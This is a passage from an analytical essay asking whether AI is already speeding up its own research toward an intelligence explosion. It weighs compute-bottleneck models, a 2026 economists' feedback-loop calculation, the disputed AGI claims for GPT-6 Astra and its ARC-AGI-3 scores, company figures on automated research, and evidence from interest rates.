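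The model also treats an improvement in AI as equivalent to having more copies of it, but an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would hardly advance research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tries to correct this by giving each kind of gain its own exponent. When the technology improves by 1 per cent, AI does η per cent more research with the same computing power, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. This is closer to Loosemore and Goertzel's view, since they expected AGI to become smarter as well as more numerous. But nobody has good measurements of how much a smarter researcher adds to research compared with a second researcher.

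### Whether thinking can replace computing power

AI research needs people or machines to think of experiments and computers to run them. If the stock of computers stays fixed, a million extra AI researchers might spend their time waiting for a computer. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, two thirds of the research input then stops growing, so they divide all their estimates of r by three, which brings every one below 1.

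That calculation assumes that extra thinking can always make up for some of the missing computing power. Economists often use a formula that lets them vary this assumption:

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is mental labour and C is computing power, both set to 1 today, and the halves give them equal weight. If ρ is negative, each input needs the other. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can then go at most 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as today:

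| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives a maximum speed-up of about 30 times for a ρ of −0.2. If software efficiency doubles every six months today, it would then double about every six days. But the speed-up couldn't rise any further, and progress would slow down again as ideas kept getting harder to find. On this view, a shortage of computing power would make the acceleration temporary, and its size would depend on ρ.

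Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate from company data how easily AI companies can replace researchers with computing power. They used changes in the price of computing power relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace researchers, it should buy a lot more computing power when that becomes relatively cheap. If it needs both in fixed proportions, a change in relative price should hardly affect the mix.

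Their result depends on how they model the research. In their main model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so AI could keep accelerating without more computers. Their alternative model accounts for the largest experiments needing more computing power as AI systems grow. In that model, the substitutability, σ, is about 0, so adding labour without adding computers produces no progress. They had little data, particularly on research computing and wages. Both later worked with Cunningham on the 2026 paper, which calls these findings inconclusive.

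A commenter on Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* made a good historical argument that researchers and computing power can easily substitute for each other. The ratio between the two has changed by several orders of magnitude over the history of AI. If neither could replace the other, a shortage of one should have halted research by now. Davidson replied that he found the argument compelling against the simple formula, but less so if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the leading AI systems. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on the same point, so the dispute is largely about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

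There is some evidence that small experiments can predict how larger systems will perform. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better software also reduces the computing power every experiment needs, and Eth and Davidson expect that AI researchers would design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. But predicting how well a known design will perform is easier than discovering which new design will work at full size.

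Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that recent software improvements have helped large AI systems much more than small ones. This counts against relying on small experiments. In the extreme case, better software would soon stop helping unless the computing power used for training also grew. But researchers may have found improvements for large systems because they were building larger systems every year. With a fixed stock of computers, they would look for other kinds of improvement, and nobody knows how many there are.

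Training time could be another bottleneck, since the largest systems take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to finish sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could train a system with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time on the same hardware. Training time would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as companies could keep trading efficiency for speed. A company could also add hardware by selling better AI and buying more computers with the money. Companies already do this, but each round has to wait for new chips.

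### The 2026 calculation

Cunningham and colleagues, a team of nine economists, have made the most careful attempt so far to work out whether AI progress is already speeding itself up. Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. The team looks for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress gets faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training computers. This acceleration can be temporary, and it doesn't have to lead to the infinite progress of the runaway case.

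Their test multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

1. *The return to research.* Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1.
2. *The extra research that comes from better AI.* They measure AI ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The question is how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point.
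3. *The extra ability that comes from better software.* From the past relationship between computing power and index scores, they estimate this at 6.5.

They had no direct evidence for the second number, so they calculated the threshold it would have to reach, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

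They then made a rough estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clearly measurable benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, which would give the loop a little over half the strength it needs. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

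The 9 per cent figure is generous in one respect, because the engineers reported the gain themselves and probably overestimated it. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4 per cent. The engineers' tasks are also only part of AI research, so speeding them up fourfold wouldn't speed up all of it fourfold.

Other choices could reverse the result. The assumption that software efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study, and the paper lists several other estimates. With research effort still tripling, they change the threshold as follows:

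| Yearly improvement in software | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of building a model. If it is right, the 9 per cent gain would already be enough, unless research effort has grown much faster than the paper assumes.

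The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If productivity had stayed flat for the first eight points and then risen fourfold over the last eight, each recent point would have raised it by about 19 per cent. The calculation is therefore better evidence that AI progress wasn't self-reinforcing over the whole period than that it isn't now. In a July 2026 research note (METR, 2026), two of the economists called an earlier version of the calculation "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

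### Short bursts and low-hanging fruit

Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is very likely to be better at improving some parts of AI systems than others, which would cause temporary "growth spurts". If a system uses half its computing power on each of two programs and AI can improve only one of them, the system can never become more than twice as efficient, however good the improvements are. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

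An acceleration could also be narrow. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, and much of AI research is work of this kind, such as making a program run faster. AI systems might get rapidly better at raising their own benchmark scores, and at mathematics and programming, without getting much better at work whose success is hard to measure. Such systems would resemble the specialist AI researcher missing from Goertzel's levels more than his AGI. The acceleration might not stay narrow, though, since such a system could discover a method for learning new skills quickly.

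Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent working on a program to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks the apples it can reach, and people still have to pick the rest. A large harvest on the first day is therefore weak evidence of how much the robot will pick in the following week. To reach more apples, it would need to grow taller, and the low apples help with that only if they include the improvements that make AI better at research.

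METR has measured something like this in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4 per cent each. A gain of 1 per cent took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. People had already found nearly all the available improvements, so the same models might do much better on a program that nobody had spent years improving.

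## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

Loosemore and Goertzel predict an intelligence explosion only after somebody has built an AGI that can do the work of a good AI researcher. The models that achieved so little in the NanoGPT contest count against that prediction only if they were AGIs of this kind. The prediction can be tested only once a system is an AGI by Goertzel's standard and understands AI design well enough to improve it. Until then, the pace of AI research shows only how strong the feedback is now.

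### The claims for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train the model, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

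Neither gave a definition or named a test. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts this as Huang's third announcement of AGI. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that standard in September. The technology analyst Gil Luria told her that Astra could in theory create such a company, but that this would remain hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, had built one.

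Both men also have money at stake, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips. That doesn't make them wrong, but without a definition, nobody else can check their statements. People at OpenAI also drew different lessons from their progress. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

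### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the annual AGI conference, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Goertzel leads the society, so its view is probably close to his, although he may not have written it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from the position that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The society therefore didn't pick one, and looked at a long list of candidates, including these:

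| Test | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Imitation Game (the Turing test) | Converse as a person would |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for by its design |
| Coffee Test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Robot Student Test | Enrol at a university and pass the courses |
| Employment Test | Do ordinary paid jobs |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games |
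| Marcus-Brundage test | Complete at least eight of ten very different tasks |

The list also covers Atari games, robots, self-driving cars and automated laboratories.

The society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet justify calling Astra an AGI, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports. It separated direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, for example, it had only results from earlier GPT models. This leaves open whether Astra is an AGI, because nobody has given it most of the tests.

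Astra's scores on ordinary benchmarks are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These tests have no common scale, so the scores alone don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer. Still, a person who could solve nearly all of those mathematics problems would be unlikely to fail more than a quarter of a set of computer tasks.

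The society also warned against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model found the proof and that Astra then helped formalize and verify it. Other mathematicians still had to check the proof. Even if it is right, it isn't evidence that Astra could have found it.

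This is a sensible rule for deciding whether Astra is an AGI, since Goertzel's definition requires one system to apply what it learns in one domain to another. The rule matters less for an intelligence explosion, because ten specialized systems that could together do AI research would benefit a company about as much as one generalist would.

The society's list is also broader than Loosemore and Goertzel's argument requires. A machine that can't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen might still be an excellent AI researcher. The Employment Test comes closest of the tests in the table to what their argument requires, if one of the jobs is AI research.

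### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The strongest evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan how to win. People can solve all the games. The benchmark also counts how many actions a player uses, because the non-profit that runs it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

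ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two top scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The games were equally new to the model in both cases. The difference is in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down.
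- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit.

Playing with the Standard harness is a little like solving a puzzle with severe memory loss and a notebook. How much this matters becomes clear when the model has less time to reason:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
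|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra solved nearly everything when its reasoning was preserved, even at the lowest effort setting, but got less than two-thirds of the possible score when its reasoning was not preserved, even at maximum effort. Memory therefore limited its performance more than reasoning did.

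The Standard score is fairer for ranking Astra against other companies' models, because every model faces the same conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that the higher score relied on software that rival developers can't use. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their earlier moves. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness too, and Astra can't do that yet.

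ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI, since a machine might solve a game only after far more trial and error.

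Astra was much less efficient with money. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same sum would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. This cost would greatly lower Astra's score on Goertzel's "efficient" measure of intelligence, which divides success by the resources used, though prices for a given ability have usually fallen fast.

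These games are close to Goertzel's own test for telling AGI from narrow AI, which is to change the task and see whether the system adapts by itself or needs a programmer to adapt it. Astra adapted without a programmer's help. That counts against his 2023 description of language models as "closed-scope", at least for games of this type. But all of the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize stresses that the real world is far less tidy. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

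In a separate setup that let Astra run its own code, it built tools as it played. For a maze game, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat, then a model of moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. This resembles self-improvement a little, because the tools improved Astra's performance, but only at that maze. An intelligence explosion would also require the tools to make Astra better at writing tools, and nothing in the result suggests that they did.

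### Goertzel's verdict

According to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI*, in August 2025 Goertzel called GPT-5 Pro "a remarkable technical achievement" and found it useful for formatting research papers, but didn't consider it an AGI. When he spoke to Shapira in 2026, shortly before Astra, he repeated his 2023 complaints about language models' creativity and grounding in reality, and added that the models were somewhat lacking in self-understanding and common sense.

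Goertzel's main technical complaint was that the models don't keep learning while they work, as a brain does. A company trains a model, freezes it, and sells the frozen version until the next one is ready. It does this partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns something new overwrites what it learned before. Companies work around the problem by attaching external memory to the frozen model, which Goertzel thinks makes sense for selling products but not for building AGI.

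Astra's results fit this complaint better than the headline score suggests. The Provider Adapter gave the model a better memory for the length of a game, and the model's score rose by more than half. But there is no evidence that the model itself changed during the game. If Goertzel is right, such a model should master one game after another without becoming a much better player from the experience. One test would be to have a model work in the same laboratory for six months, without retraining, and check whether it improves as a new employee would.

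However, frozen models may be less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion than he thinks. Each model stays the same, but its successor can learn from its work. A series of frozen models could therefore still improve recursively, though more slowly than a mind that learned continuously.

The lack of creativity would be a more serious problem for an AI researcher. Goertzel told Shapira that nobody was trying to fix it, because companies can automate much of the economy without creativity. He also pointed out that modern systems are no longer pure language models. When part of the code for Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, accidentally became public, it contained about 600,000 lines of conventional software around the model. He takes this as evidence that scale isn't enough. It could equally be evidence that commercial companies are already combining methods as he recommends,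 and that AGI could come from them rather than from a project like his.

### Marcus and the other judges

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized companies' claims about language models, was unusually positive about Astra at first. The forum user gleem quotes him in *On Progress Toward AGI* as saying that several reports suggested "a genuine advance". Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, which represent objects and rules explicitly, and he felt vindicated because Astra builds them. In one game, Astra used a shorthand it had invented to note the lengths of mechanisms and the order in which to change them.

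This supports only part of his view. It suggests that symbolic models are useful for this kind of problem, as he and Goertzel both expected. But Astra seems to have developed its notation as it played, without designers writing one for each game. If large networks learn to make symbolic models when they need them, there is less reason to build a separate symbolic component.

Marcus rejected the claim that AGI had arrived. In a reply to Huang quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he called the announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He had already argued, with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he estimated that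 Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Marcus and Brundage regard meeting eight as strong evidence of generality.

Those criteria vary widely in difficulty. They include laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours, which ordinary people do all the time, but also writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester objects that several describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. That seems fair for the screenplay, since hardly any well-educated adults could write one. But the objection isn't enough to defend Huang's claim, because a system that meets one or two of the ten must also fail some of the easier ones.

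Forrester's analysts classify Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools. They also accept that it learns only within a single session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. Goertzel could agree with all these observations and still say Astra isn't an AGI, so the disagreement is mostly about what "AGI" means.

Walsh expects a different kind of failure, in which Astra can't do trivial things that an eight-year-old can. He told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found any. He is very probably right, but such gaps would count against Astra mainly under Goertzel's later, "human-capable" standard, which requires a machine to match people in each major respect.

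Astra clearly isn't an AGI by that later standard, but there is now a reasonable case that it is a weak AGI by the older test of transfer between domains. Neither test shows whether it could improve its own design, because a machine could be good at new games and still be a poor AI researcher.

### How much AI research the AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on AI's role in their research and development. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

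A rise like that in six months is remarkable, but the measure has two problems. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so one version of Claude may have been judging how much another had contributed. The measure also tracks Claude's share of the work rather than how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and gave no help with anything else, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The share could even rise without saving anybody time. If Claude makes small experiments easy to run, a laboratory will run many more of them, and Claude will lead a larger part of a larger total while people work as long as before.

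Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on the model's testing that accompanied its release in September, is more direct and reports no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This is compatible with both the 26 per cent and the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported earlier. A fourfold gain on some tasks doubles overall speed only if those tasks make up two thirds of the work.

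An acceleration of "less than twofold" could mean 1.8 times, which would be very large by the standards of any other industry, or 1.05 times, which would hardly matter. Anthropic is also assessing itself and has mixed incentives, since a big speed-up would impress investors but strengthen the case for tighter safeguards.

On 6 September OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

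That figure leaves out the failures, so the share of all such tasks that the system completed alone must be lower still. An assistant that needs help once in an afternoon can be very useful, and OpenAI's researchers may well get more done. The interventions matter more for an intelligence explosion, because each one holds up a fast machine until a person responds. An intern is also far below Loosemore and Goertzel's AGI, which has to match the best researchers. Loosemore and Goertzel would expect a system like this to speed up growth but not to cause an explosion yet.

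Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent check in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, so the models couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two papers judged the results and rejected both. When the team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

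Two papers are very little evidence, and Astra might have done better. The judges had already answered the same questions themselves, so they knew where the difficulties lay but may have been hard to please. Competent engineering with unconvincing research is what one would expect if Goertzel's complaint about creativity is right. Somebody who expects steady progress would say that the models learned to program first and will learn to do research next. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models to tell these views apart. If the engineering kept improving for several years and the judges still rejected the results, Goertzel's explanation would look much stronger.

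### Whether progress has sped up

If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, AI should be improving faster than before. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The difference is small enough to ignore, so the index shows fast progress but no clear acceleration from automated research.

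It is early to expect a speed-up, because Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research until February and a new method takes months to reach a finished model. Walsh's objection about measurement also applies, because nobody knows whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. Good ideas may also be getting harder to find while AI supplies the extra effort to find them, which would keep the line steady. A steady line also fits Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, in which the feedback had a little over half the strength it needed.

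In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looks for signs of acceleration in OpenAI's data and reads the models' results on the company's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the models have been improving faster at mathematics and games than at the work that would let them improve themselves, as sceptics would expect. But this is one outsider's reading of one company's tests, and a model can also speed up research by taking over routine programming while getting no better at the hardest tasks.

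Senior people at the companies still take the possibility of an explosion seriously. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the September paper on the subject with Hinton, Bengio and others. Pachocki and Clark can see their companies' unpublished results, which gives their concern some weight, but the value of those companies depends on AI becoming very powerful.

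Goertzel expects human-level AGI in about 2029 and a massive jump in capability within a year after that, so two more years of steady progress would be consistent with his prediction. If larger language models alone set off an explosion before then, that would support his prediction but show that he was wrong about what the models lack. If Thorstad is right, AI will do an ever larger share of research while the speed of progress hardly changes. If Claude led 90 per cent of Anthropic's research and the index still rose by 15 points a year, that would be very strong evidence that something other than thinking was holding progress back.

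Companies may slow down on purpose, which Chalmers's argument allows for, since a deliberate halt is one of his defeaters. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and executives have jointly called for slower research. Slow progress in 2027 might therefore be due to company policy rather than to AI itself, and the best public model may be well behind the best one in existence.

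### What investors expect

Signs of an approaching singularity should also appear outside the laboratories. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg to look at the real interest rate, the return on safe loans after inflation. People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to be much richer soon, and this drives rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors believed forecasts of 10 per cent growth, real rates would be near 10 per cent.

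Real interest rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centres, which now runs at about 2 per cent of GDP a year. Astra's release added very little to the rise. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that when a company releases a major model, yields on long-term Treasury bonds drop by over 0.1 percentage points on average and don't recover for weeks. Halperin thinks this suggests that investors were disappointed.

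Share prices are harder to interpret. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2 per cent while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 per cent. Halperin points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, that competition might keep their profits low, and that higher interest rates would reduce the present value of any company's future earnings. A real AGI could therefore make Nvidia's shares fall.

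He distrusts share prices partly because, he suggests, the dangers of powerful AI might push investors out of shares and into Treasuries and gold. That possibility also weakens his own test, because buying Treasuries lowers their yields. A fall in yields after a new model comes out could mean that investors were disappointed by it or that they were frightened of it.

Halperin expects the next five years to bring a boom like that of the dot-com years, but twice as fast and twice as hard. He doesn't think AGI has arrived. Over the weekend of Huang's announcement, he asked the older GPT-5.6 to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

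Interest rates are better evidence about a singularity than about an intelligence explosion. Investors care about economic growth, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly industries adopt new technology, AI could improve enormously inside a few data centres while the economy grew by 2 or 3 per cent a year. Real rates would then stay low for some time after an intelligence explosion had begun.
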